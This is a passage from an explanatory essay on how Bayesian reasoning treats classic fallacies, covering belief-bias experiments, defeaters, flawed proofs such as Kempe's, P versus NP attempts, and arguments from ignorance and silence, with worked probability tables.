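| 10% of nights | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 50% of nights | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% of nights | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If only rain ever wets the street, both forms of argument give certainty, because the street is then wet if and only if it rained. People often mean "if and only if" when they say "if". For example, people normally understand "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" to mean also that you won't get the money if you don't mow it. A teenager who doesn't mow the lawn and concludes that he won't be paid has denied the antecedent, but he has understood the offer correctly.

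The table also shows the difference between two ways of responding to a bad premise. Suppose a woman argues that the street must be wet because it rained, and the street is wet on 10% of dry nights. If a critic shows only that she had no grounds for thinking it rained, her credence that the street is wet should return to its earlier value of 0.28. If the critic shows that it did not rain, her credence should fall to 0.10, because the critic has given her some evidence against her conclusion as well as removing her evidence for it.

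Philosophers disagree about how much credit affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent deserve. Korb extends his partial defence of the traditional fallacies to deductive ones. Luciano Floridi calls them "quick and dirty" versions of Bayes's theorem, in which the reasoner ignores the chance of a false alarm. Mark Stone defends denying the antecedent with a textbook example: if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony; he didn't embezzle them; so he isn't guilty of a felony. Stone thinks it is easy but irrelevant to reply that Carl might be selling drugs in the next county.

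Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, answer that the reply is relevant. Stone's argument works only because few people are guilty of some other felony, a fact neither premise mentions. They give a lottery example in which an argument fails because of what its premises leave out. Players choose six numbers out of 49 and must match all six to win. If the first number on a ticket doesn't match, the ticket doesn't win. Suppose the first number does match. Denying the antecedent leads to the conclusion that the ticket wins. The match makes winning about eight times as likely, but the chance is still only about one in 1.7 million.

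Godden and Zenker conclude that these arguments give no reason for their conclusions unless further assumptions hold. They are right about conditionals that allow exceptions. "If someone with a cold takes zinc, they will probably be well within a week" is true even if zinc does nothing, because most people recover within a week anyway. In that case, learning that someone recovered within a week would be no evidence that they had taken zinc.

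For conditionals without exceptions, the conclusion seems too strong. If rain always wets the street, then a wet street must raise the probability of rain at least a little, unless the street was certain to be wet or the question of rain was already settled. More generally, both fallacious forms raise the probability of their conclusions whenever C is more likely if A is true than if A is false:

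P(C | A) > P(C | not-A)

How much they raise it depends on the size of this difference and on the priors. In the lottery example, the premises support the conclusion but leave it very improbable. Godden and Zenker are still right in their central point that anyone who wants to rely on such an argument for something important should first find out how often C happens without A.

### Can anyone prove that an argument is invalid?

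A critic who says "that's affirming the consequent" usually means that the argument is invalid because it has that form. Gerald Massey objected that valid arguments have invalid forms too, and this is true even of affirming the consequent. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, gives an example that affirms the consequent but has the conclusion "Either all men are mortal or some men are not mortal." Since this conclusion cannot be false, the argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so it counts as valid. Massey concluded that logic is asymmetric, because fitting a valid form proves that an argument is valid but fitting an invalid form does not prove that it is invalid.

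Gary Iseminger replied with a form that has no valid instances: "p or not-p; so q and not-q." Its premise is always true and its conclusion is always false. Few people argue like this, so the reply refutes Massey's thesis as stated but doesn't help anyone criticise an ordinary argument. Bowles tries to do that by considering forms such as "Most Xs are Ys; so this X is a Y", whose premise makes the conclusion probable but not certain. Some arguments of this form are valid for unusual reasons, such as having a conclusion that can't be false. But Bowles thinks that when an argument has no such peculiarity, its form explains why it is invalid.

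Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, denies the asymmetry. He argues that people can justify calling an argument valid or invalid only to a greater or lesser degree, and that both kinds of justification rest on formally invalid arguments. One reason to think so is that the logical form of an everyday argument usually isn't explicit. A critic has to decide, for example, whether "if" in the offer about the lawn means "if and only if", and the argument may be valid on one reading and invalid on the other.

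Massey's objection therefore leaves ordinary criticism of arguments mostly intact. If an everyday argument fits the form of affirming the consequent, that is good evidence, though not proof, that it is invalid. A critic can strengthen the case by describing a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as a burst pipe on a dry night. The example also bears on how confident we should be in the conclusion, which depends partly on how often pipes burst.

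### When the conclusion is incredible

Someone who knows that an argument is valid may still be right not to believe its conclusion. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), distinguished logic, which is about what follows from what, from reasoning, which is about how to change one's beliefs. A person who believes the premises of a valid argument and notices what they entail can either accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

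Suppose a vet puts a kitten on the scales and the display reads 40 kilograms. If the scales are accurate, the kitten weighs 40 kilograms. A minute ago the vet was confident that the scales were accurate, so she has a valid argument from premises she believed. But she should reject its conclusion and infer that the scales are broken.

Adams's result supports the same conclusion. If A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has to change at least one of them on discovering the entailment, but could restore consistency by raising B to 0.9, lowering A to 0.1, or moving both to a value in between.

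In a blog post, MacIver, in *Bayesian reasoners shouldn't believe logical arguments*, works through a case with these numbers. The person at first treats A and B as independent, which gives four possibilities:

- A and B are both true: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- A is true and B is false: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- A is false and B is true: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- A and B are both false: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Learning for certain that A implies B rules out the second possibility, and the other three add up to 0.19. The new credence in B is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. The new credence in A is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. The argument has made the person much more confident in its conclusion but roughly halved their confidence in the premise A. If they are only 90% sure that A implies B, their credence in B ends at about 0.47.

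The result is different if B was very improbable to start with. With a prior of 0.001 for B and the same 0.9 for A, the calculation leaves both at about 0.01. Almost all of the change is in the probability of the premise, as it was with the vet's scales. The exact figures assume that A and B are independent at first, which is often unrealistic. Even without that assumption, the belief with less support is usually the one we should revise.

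Valid arguments are therefore also useful for challenging their own premises. When a philosopher derives an absurd conclusion from an opponent's principles, she hopes he will give up one of the principles rather than accept the conclusion. The better her reasoning is, the more pressure it puts on him to do so.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

The vet was right to let an incredible conclusion count against her premises. Psychologists have found that people also let it count against the reasoning, and that they judge reasoning too favorably when its conclusion is believable. This tendency is called belief bias.

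Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three experiments with students at Plymouth Polytechnic. In the first, 24 students each read four short passages written like current affairs articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a conclusion followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true. Half of the conclusions followed and half didn't, and half of each kind were believable. The examples below have the same premises.

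- Valid but unbelievable: No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.
- Invalid but believable: No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The believable conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises leave open the possibility that expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the same proportion as for valid ones.

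| Students who said the conclusion followed | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

The later experiments tested other explanations. In the second, one group saw the two premises without the surrounding passage and showed the same pattern. In the third, Evans and colleagues told students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the passage. Two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

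Validity also affected students' answers. When conclusions were unbelievable, students accepted about half of the valid arguments but very few of the invalid ones. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 29 students who accepted it mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Students who attended to the premises may have reasoned better, although some might have mentioned the premises only to justify an answer they had already chosen.

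Evans and colleagues suggested that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Later researchers have questioned whether belief affects the reasoning at all. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) describe two competing explanations. Believable conclusions may make arguments seem stronger, or they may lead people to require less of an argument before calling it valid.

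Researchers can separate a general readiness to say "valid" from the ability to judge validity by making people choose between two arguments, because that readiness doesn't help them choose. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms at once and judged which was valid. They showed no sign of belief bias. This suggests that much of the original effect came from lower standards for believable conclusions rather than from an inability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

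The experiments in *Necessity, possibility and belief* included abstract or neutral conclusions to help show whether people mainly favor believable conclusions or reject unbelievable ones. Participants showed a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions, with significant evidence that they also accepted believable ones more often than neutral ones.

The students in Plymouth treated a believable conclusion as a clue that the argument was valid, but it carried no information. Believable conclusions were equally common among valid and invalid arguments, so the likelihood ratio for validity given a believable conclusion was exactly 1. Outside the laboratory, an unbelievable conclusion is a good reason to look for a mistake in the premises or the reasoning, but a believable one is a much weaker reason to stop looking, since people often argue badly for things that everyone already knows.

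## Why a failed argument does not refute its conclusion

The students in Plymouth judged reasoning by its conclusion. People also make the opposite mistake and judge a conclusion by the reasoning given for it. For example, a critic hears the friend's story about her cold, correctly calls it *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, and concludes that zinc doesn't work. This mistake is called the argument from fallacy, or the fallacy fallacy.

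This inference fails because anyone can invent a bad argument for any claim and another for its negation. One person says that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even because he likes even numbers, and another says that it is odd because she likes odd ones. If bad arguments refuted their conclusions, the number would be neither even nor odd. (For the same reason, catching the critic in an argument from fallacy doesn't show that zinc works.)

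Good arguments can be hard to find even for true claims. Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to fallacies, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took over three centuries to prove it and produced many invalid arguments in that time, including Andrew Wiles's first version of the eventual proof.

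People may make this mistake because a sound argument does guarantee a true conclusion. Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy* suggests that they expect an unsound argument to guarantee a false one in the same way. The rule "if the argument is bad, the conclusion is false" is logically equivalent to "if the conclusion is true, the argument is good". So a student who accepts an invalid argument because he agrees with its conclusion relies on the same false rule as the critic who rejects zinc.

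### Undercutting and rebutting

In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) distinguishes two kinds of defeater, or information that defeats a reason for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. In his example of undercutting, an object looks red, which gives you a reason to think it is red. Then you learn that it is under red lights, which can make things look red when they aren't. You have lost your reason to think the object is red, but you haven't gained a reason to think it is some other colour, since red objects look red in red light too.

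McGrath (2021) gives an example from journalism in *Undercutting Defeat*. A news site reports that an official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. If two respected newspapers independently report that he did not, their reports rebut the story. If you learn instead that the site relied on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter, that undercuts the story.

A charge of fallacy is normally an undercutting defeater. The critic of the zinc argument objects to the step from "she recovered" to "zinc works", and the objection would be just as good if zinc did work. *Pollock’s Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two kinds of defeater leave out some important ways of attacking an argument. For instance, a critic can dispute a premise. The effect then depends on whether she shows that the premise is false or only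 that it is unsupported, as in the case of the rain and the wet street.

Likelihood ratios make Pollock's distinction more precise. Suppose a curator thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular artist painted an unsigned work. A laboratory reports that the pigments match those in the artist's other work. She thinks a match is 90% likely if the painting is genuine and 15% likely if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and her credence rises to 72%.

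Then the laboratory admits that it tested the wrong painting. The report was equally likely to show a match whether or not her painting is genuine, so its likelihood ratio is really 1, and her credence should return to 0.30. By contrast, a letter that suggests the artist had stopped painting by then would be evidence that the painting is not genuine. If such a letter is six times as likely to exist when the painting is not genuine, its likelihood ratio is 1/6, and someone who started at 0.30 and saw only the letter should end at 0.07.

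The table adds one more piece of evidence, a supplier's stamp on the canvas with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Evidence that the curator counts | Odds that the painting is genuine | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| Pigment report (ratio 6) | 18 to 7 | 0.72 |
| Pigment report, later withdrawn | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
| Letter (ratio 1/6) | 1 to 14 | 0.07 |
| Pigment report and letter | 3 to 7 | 0.30 |
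| Pigment report and stamp | 54 to 7 | 0.89 |
| Stamp, after the report is withdrawn | 9 to 7 | 0.56 |

If the curator committed the argument from fallacy, she would treat the withdrawal of the report as if it were the letter. She would lower her estimate from 0.30 to 0.07 even though she had learned nothing against the painting.

If she has both the report and the letter, they cancel out and her credence is 0.30, the same as when she had no evidence. If the laboratory then withdraws its report, her credence should fall to 0.07, because only the letter is left. If she has the report and the stamp instead, the withdrawal should leave her at 0.56, well above her initial 0.30. When an argument fails, a person's credence should return to whatever the rest of their evidence supports, which is the original prior only if they have no other evidence.

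The figure of 0.56 is correct only if the stamp is independent of the report. If the same laboratory had identified the stamp from the same wrong painting, the curator would lose both pieces of evidence and return to 0.30. People who offer five arguments for a claim often rely on the same assumption in all of them, and a critic who discredits that assumption removes much more support than a critic who refutes a single argument.

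### Whether the listener had counted the argument

When a fallacy is exposed, people should lower their credence in the conclusion only to the extent that they had relied on the argument. Suppose the laboratory announces its mistake at a meeting. The curator had accepted the report, so she should go from 0.72 to 0.30. Someone who had suspected a mistake and given the report a likelihood ratio of only 2 should go from 0.46 to 0.30. A colleague who had never heard of the report should stay at 0.30, and so should a chemist who had read it and noticed at once that the sample number was wrong.

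In public debates, people often misjudge how much a failed argument should change their confidence in its conclusion. A sceptic hears a weak argument for a claim, gives it no weight, and then becomes even more sceptical when someone explains what is wrong with it. The argument never raised his confidence, so learning of its flaws gives him no reason to lower it. A supporter can make the opposite mistake by agreeing that the argument is worthless but keeping the confidence it gave her.

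Many objections weaken an argument without destroying it. Suppose the laboratory says it mixed up half of that day's samples at random, and that a report on some other painting would have a 15% chance of showing a match. The probability of a match is then 52.5% if the curator's painting is genuine (halfway between 90% and 15%) and still 15% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, and her credence should be 0.60. This is closer to 0.72 than to 0.30 because the match is some evidence that the laboratory tested the right painting.

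McGrath notes that an objection can both undercut and rebut. If the curator learns that the dealer swapped the samples deliberately, she can no longer rely on the report, and she also has a reason to doubt that the painting is genuine, since a dealer with a genuine painting would have little reason to cheat. A bad argument can sometimes be evidence against its own conclusion too, as when an expert who should have a better argument doesn't offer one.

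Philosophers disagree about whether an undercutting defeater works only on people who know what their belief is based on. Scott Sturgeon's example, which McGrath adapts, involves a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by its taste but actually relies on its smell. She decides a batch is fine, then receives misleading information that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon thinks her belief is still justified, because she doesn't think it depends on smell. In his view, a defeater of this kind works only in combination with a belief about where the first belief came from.

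McGrath accepts that cases like this are a problem for Pollock when a belief rests directly on perception. But he argues that Pollock is roughly right about beliefs that people infer from other beliefs, including those they form by accepting arguments. If the curator inferred from the report that the painting was genuine, then a fault in the report removes that justification, even if she has no views about how she formed her belief. In practice, though, she may have forgotten whether the report contributed to her 0.72, and then she won't know how much to lower it.

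### When the flaw is in the reasoning itself

A reader can discover that a mathematical proof is invalid just by thinking, which the curator could not have done with the laboratory's mistake. This is a problem for Bayesians, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian would therefore be certain of every theorem before anyone proved it and would see immediately whether any proof was valid, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Her probability for a theorem could never start at 0.30, rise to 0.72 and come back down.

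The requirement follows from the betting argument for the rules of probability. A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so anyone who bets against one is sure to lose. But Garber points out in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that being ignorant of the smallest prime above a million seems no more irrational than being ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

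Garber was trying to solve Clark Glymour's puzzle about evidence in science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and this greatly increased his confidence in the theory. But astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and conditioning on something already certain doesn't change any other probability. Garber answered that Einstein had learned something else, that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he thought of the theory.

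To allow for such discoveries, Garber proposed using probability theory like a pocket calculator, entering only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. One of these can be "H entails E". The calculator treats this sentence as a single unit and ignores its internal structure, just as it would with "Mercury's orbit has an anomaly". As far as the calculator is concerned, there are possible states in which the sentence is true and others in which it is false, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1 without committing anyone to a bet that is sure to lose. Garber added one condition, which in effect says that if H is true and H entails E, then E must be true:

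P(H and E and "H entails E") = P(H and "H entails E")

He proved that people can satisfy this condition and still be uncertain about every entailment, except in the extreme case where H is a tautology and E is a contradiction.

A similar method applies when someone finds a flaw in a proof. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a credence of 0.30, then reads a proof of it that she is 60% sure is valid. If the proof is valid, the conjecture is true (assuming she accepts the axioms). If it isn't, she has learned nothing about the conjecture, and her credence should stay at 0.30. Her credence after reading the proof should therefore be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72. When a colleague shows her a gap in the proof that nobody can fill, it should return to 0.30. These figures are the same as the curator's, although here nobody has observed anything about the outside world.

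van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, objected that Garber's condition is too weak to make the new sentence mean "H entails E". The sentence "H and E are both true" satisfies the condition too, and nobody would confuse that with an entailment. A better account would also say when someone has to accept that H entails E, but van Fraassen argued that the most promising rule for this would bring the original problem back. By that rule, anyone already certain of E would also have to be certain that H entails it.

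Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, repeats an objection by Ellery Eells. The calculator gives some logical truths, such as "if it is raining, it is raining", a probability of 1, but it can give others of the same kind a lower probability just because they are hidden inside a unit. Howson calls this "selective blindness". He also thinks Garber misdescribes the science. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit confirmed relativity, whereas on Garber's account the confirmation came from a fact about logic. Later philosophers, including Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, replaced entailment with the broader idea of a satisfactory explanation, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these newer solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

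Howson's point about physics does not affect the mathematician, because she learned a fact about a proof and has no observation that could confirm the theorem. Van Fraassen's objection is harder to avoid. The calculation used only the fact that a valid proof guarantees its theorem, and it does not explain what would make 60% a reasonable credence in the proof's validity. Garber's method shows how to change one's mind consistently after finding a flaw, but it gives little help in deciding how much to trust the proof beforehand.

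### Flawed proofs of true theorems

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, an article in an online history of mathematics, the London barrister Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879. He received great acclaim for it and became a Fellow of the Royal Society.

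Kempe's main idea was a way of recolouring part of a map. Suppose only one region is still uncoloured, and its four neighbours are red, yellow, green and blue, in that order around it. Kempe would start at the red neighbour and follow every chain of adjacent red or green regions.

- If no chain reaches the green neighbour, swap red and green in all the regions connected to the red neighbour in this way. That neighbour becomes green, which leaves red free for the last region.
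- If a chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the yellow neighbour off from the blue one. Then the same trick works with yellow and blue.

This is correct. But when the last region has five neighbours, Kempe sometimes made two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the second swap can spoil the first. Kempe reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he couldn't fix it.

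Heawood's paper undercut Kempe's proof but did not rebut the theorem, since he had not found a map that needed five colours. A mathematician convinced by Kempe's proof in 1879 should have gone back to roughly what he thought before. If he had concluded that some map needs five colours, he would have been wrong, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed when they proved the theorem in 1976.

Kempe's failed argument was also useful. Heawood used its valid parts to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken's proof still relied on Kempe's chains. Meanwhile, other mathematicians had proved the theorem for small maps, with up to 25 regions by 1922 and up to 95 by 1976. These results ruled out more and more possible counterexamples, which gave people some reason to believe the theorem before it had a proof.

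P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Computer scientists have collected failed proofs that the two classes are the same and failed proofs that they differ. As of late 2026, nobody had established which is true.

Woeginger's *The P-versus-NP page* (2016) lists 116 attempts to settle whether P equals NP. It labels 61 of them as arguing that P equals NP and 49 as arguing that it doesn't. The other six have a different label or none. Either P equals NP or it doesn't, so at least 49 of these attempts have a true conclusion.

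The number of failed proofs on each side is also a poor guide to which side is right. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020), Ken Regan reports a poll in which about 80% of respondents believed that P does not equal NP. Yet most of the attempts on Woeginger's list argue that P equals NP. Regan suggests that this may be because people find it easier to imagine that they have found one fast method than that they have ruled out infinitely many.

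Some refutations rule out a whole type of argument. In the 1980s Ted Swart tried to prove that P equals NP by translating the travelling salesman problem, a hard problem about routes, into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Mihalis Yannakakis proved that any symmetric linear program for this problem must be exponentially large, so no proof like Swart's could work. Woeginger describes Yannakakis's paper as the only one on his list that experts have thoroughly checked and generally accept. It ruled out one way of proving that P equals NP, but others may exist.

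One false premise can leave many conclusions without support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about how long a computer needs to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Researchers had used it and a stronger version to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved both hypotheses false. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), warns that this "doesn't mean their implications are false". For example, the stronger hypothesis implied that no algorithm for finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection can be much faster than comparing every pair. Researchers who believed this because of the hypothesis now need another reason and should be less confident, but the refutation does not show that a much faster algorithm exists.

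### Deciding what to do when an argument fails

Fallacy Files treats criminal trials as an exception to the rule that bad arguments for a claim are no reason to reject it. If all the prosecution's arguments fail, the jury should find the defendant not guilty. But the jury is deciding what to do with the defendant, and it can do that without settling what happened.

Pollock insists that deciding what to believe is separate from deciding what to do. Someone who has equally good reasons to choose either of two picnic sites can pick one at random. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases should perhaps treat neither, if the wrong treatment would be dangerous. Both people are undecided, but the doctor has more reason to wait because a mistake could do more harm.

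In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a juror would convict only if her credence in the defendant's guilt were at least 0.95. The witnesses' testimony raises her credence to 0.67, and a fibre match with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises it to 0.99. Then the defence shows that the laboratory contaminated the fibres. Her credence returns to 0.67, and she should vote to acquit a man she thinks is probably guilty. The failure of the fibre argument changes her vote, but it does not show that he is innocent.

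Fallacy Files makes a similar exception for conspiracy theories and other implausible claims, which people may reject when the evidence falls short. The low credence in these cases comes from the prior. If someone starts with a credence of 0.01 in a conspiracy and finds that every argument for it is worthless, her credence should stay at 0.01. She is right to disbelieve the theory, but she was already right to do so before anyone argued for it. If a claim had started at 0.50, the same failures would leave her undecided.

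Appeal courts often review good decisions that a judge has defended badly. In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a tax case, the US Supreme Court called it a settled rule that an appeal court must uphold a correct decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it. Repeating the case would be pointless if it had to end the same way.

The court is stricter with government agencies, because Congress left some judgements to them rather than to judges. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), it refused to uphold an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission because the commission had relied on a mistaken reading of earlier cases. The court sent the matter back without saying that the order itself was wrong. The commission reached the same result for different reasons, and the court upheld it in 1947.

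## When missing evidence, circles and slippery slopes support a claim

Kempe's proof and the curator's pigment report did fail, but the name of a fallacy doesn't establish that an argument has failed, because many good arguments have the same form as notorious fallacies. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) compared three classic fallacies, the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope, with widely accepted arguments that have the same structure. They concluded that the fault in the textbook examples lies in their content. A critic who has recognised an argument's form therefore still has to find out how strong the argument is.

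### Looking and finding nothing

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." But "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" sounds much more reasonable. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

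The strength of the drug argument depends on how often the test catches toxic drugs and how often it gives false alarms for safe ones. For example, a pharmacologist might think there is a 50% chance that a new drug is safe. Her test catches 90% of toxic drugs and gives false alarms for 5% of safe ones, and it finds no sign that this drug is toxic.

- Probability of a clean result if the drug is safe: 0.95.
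- Probability of a clean result if it is toxic: 0.10.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.
- Posterior credence that it is safe: 9.5 / 10.5, or 0.90.

If the test catches only 10% of toxic drugs, a clean result is almost as likely for a toxic drug (0.90) as for a safe one (0.95). The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so her credence that the drug is safe rises only to 0.51. The table gives more examples, all with a prior of 0.5 and a 5% false alarm rate.

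| Toxic drugs the test catches | Credence in "safe" after a clean result | Credence in "toxic" after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, finding something is more informative than finding nothing. In the last row, it is the other way round. Writing *s* for the share of toxic drugs the test catches, *f* for its false alarm rate and *h* for the prior probability that the drug is toxic, an alarm gives more confidence in "toxic" than a clean result gives in "safe" whenever:

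*s*(1 − *s*)*h*² > *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *h*)²

With a prior of 0.5 and a test that is better than chance, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one when false alarms are rarer than missed cases. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition, so people are often right to trust positive evidence more.

Many weak searches can add up to a strong one. Fifty independent clean results from the test that catches 10% of toxic drugs have a combined likelihood ratio of about 15, which is higher than that of a single clean result from the test that catches 90%. But if all fifty tests last a week and the drug takes years to cause harm, the last forty-nine add almost no evidence.

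By this measure, the ghost argument gives its conclusion very little support. If ghosts exist, nobody will have proved that they don't. The lack of a proof is nearly as certain if ghosts don't exist, since it is hard to imagine what the proof would be. If the probability that nobody has a proof is 1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, which would raise a credence in ghosts from 0.0100 to 0.0101.

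Some philosophers think instead that the fault in arguing for ghosts this way is that it shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, reply that this labels the fault without explaining it. A lack of evidence is sometimes a good reason, and someone who gives a good reason has met the burden of proof. A critic therefore has to show the reason is weak before accusing anyone of shifting the burden.

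Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people notice these differences by asking them to judge arguments in short dialogues on two topics. People found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and fifty tests more convincing than one. They also thought a character should be more convinced by the end if he had already leaned towards the conclusion.

Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University and four new topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. The evidence came from either a good source, such as a research body, or a poor one, such as passers-by interviewed on television. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener in each dialogue should be.

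| What the researchers varied | Average rating | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the argument | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Source | More reliable: 5.58 | Less reliable: 3.21 |
| Listener's earlier view | "Fairly convinced": 4.47 | "Sort of believed": 4.32 |

All three differences were in the direction Bayes's theorem predicts, though only the source had much effect. Each participant rated every version of every dialogue, which may have drawn their attention to the changes. The dialogues also gave no figures for how reliable the sources were, so these averages can't show whether people were convinced by the right amount. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford extended the approach to circular and slippery slope arguments, again testing whether judgements of strength depend on the factors in a Bayesian calculation.

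### What silence means

The ghost argument also differs from the drug argument in that its premise is that nobody has shown the claim to be false. This could be true because people have shown the claim to be true or because they have shown nothing at all. Hahn and colleagues wondered whether arguments with this double negative might be the real fallacy, but concluded that they too vary in strength, depending on how complete the source of information is.

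Their example of a complete source is a railway timetable, which comes from Douglas Walton. A passenger wants to know whether the 13:00 from King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable does not mention Hatfield, so she infers that the train doesn't stop there. Her inference is good because timetables are supposed to list every stop. Philosophers call such a source epistemically closed. Some computer databases work on the same principle and treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it.

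A source can therefore confirm a claim, deny it or leave it out. The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1 whether the claim is true or false. Silence is evidence whenever it is more probable in one case than in the other. If the timetable lists 99% of stops and never lists a station where the train doesn't stop, silence about Hatfield is 100 times as likely if the train goes straight through. A passenger who thought a stop there was as likely as not should now be 99% sure that the train goes straight through. If she had instead looked at a poster that names only the main stations, and would mention a stop at Hatfield 20% of the time, silence would be only 1 / 0.80, or 1.25, times as likely if the train goes straight through, and she should be only 56% sure.

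Hahn and colleagues also describe an office picnic. Someone asks whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, the answer is no reason to expect him. If everybody has replied, he must be coming. If half the staff have replied, and people who are coming are as likely to have replied as people who aren't, a credence of 0.5 that Smith is coming should rise to 0.67.

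A more realistic assumption is that people who aren't coming often don't bother to reply. In the next table, 90% of people who are coming reply, compared with 40% of those who aren't, and the prior probability that Smith is coming is 0.5.

| What Smith sent | Probability if he is coming | Probability if he isn't | Credence that he is coming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A message saying yes | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
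| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| A message saying no | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

"Smith hasn't said he isn't coming" fits the first two rows, so it should raise the credence from 0.50 to 0.63. If the organiser adds that Smith hasn't replied at all, the credence should fall to 0.14. A calculation that allowed only for "yes" and "no" would miss this difference. Hahn and her co-workers later built silence into a version of Bayes's theorem and used it to explain how weak praise can lower people's opinion of someone.

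In a second experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 undergraduates judged arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. On every topic, arguments were strongest when the source directly confirmed the claim. Arguments with the double negative averaged 3.36 out of 10, so people didn't treat them as worthless. In the library case, people were more willing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing (6.16) than to infer that it was missing because the catalogue didn't say it was there (4.0).

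### Circular arguments

A premise that simply repeats the conclusion can't raise its probability. But philosophers also call an argument circular when a theory and an observation support each other. Adam Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), discusses two examples from Hahn and Oaksford:

- God exists, since the Bible tells us that he does and God is its author.
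- Electrons exist, because we can see three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are signatures of electrons.

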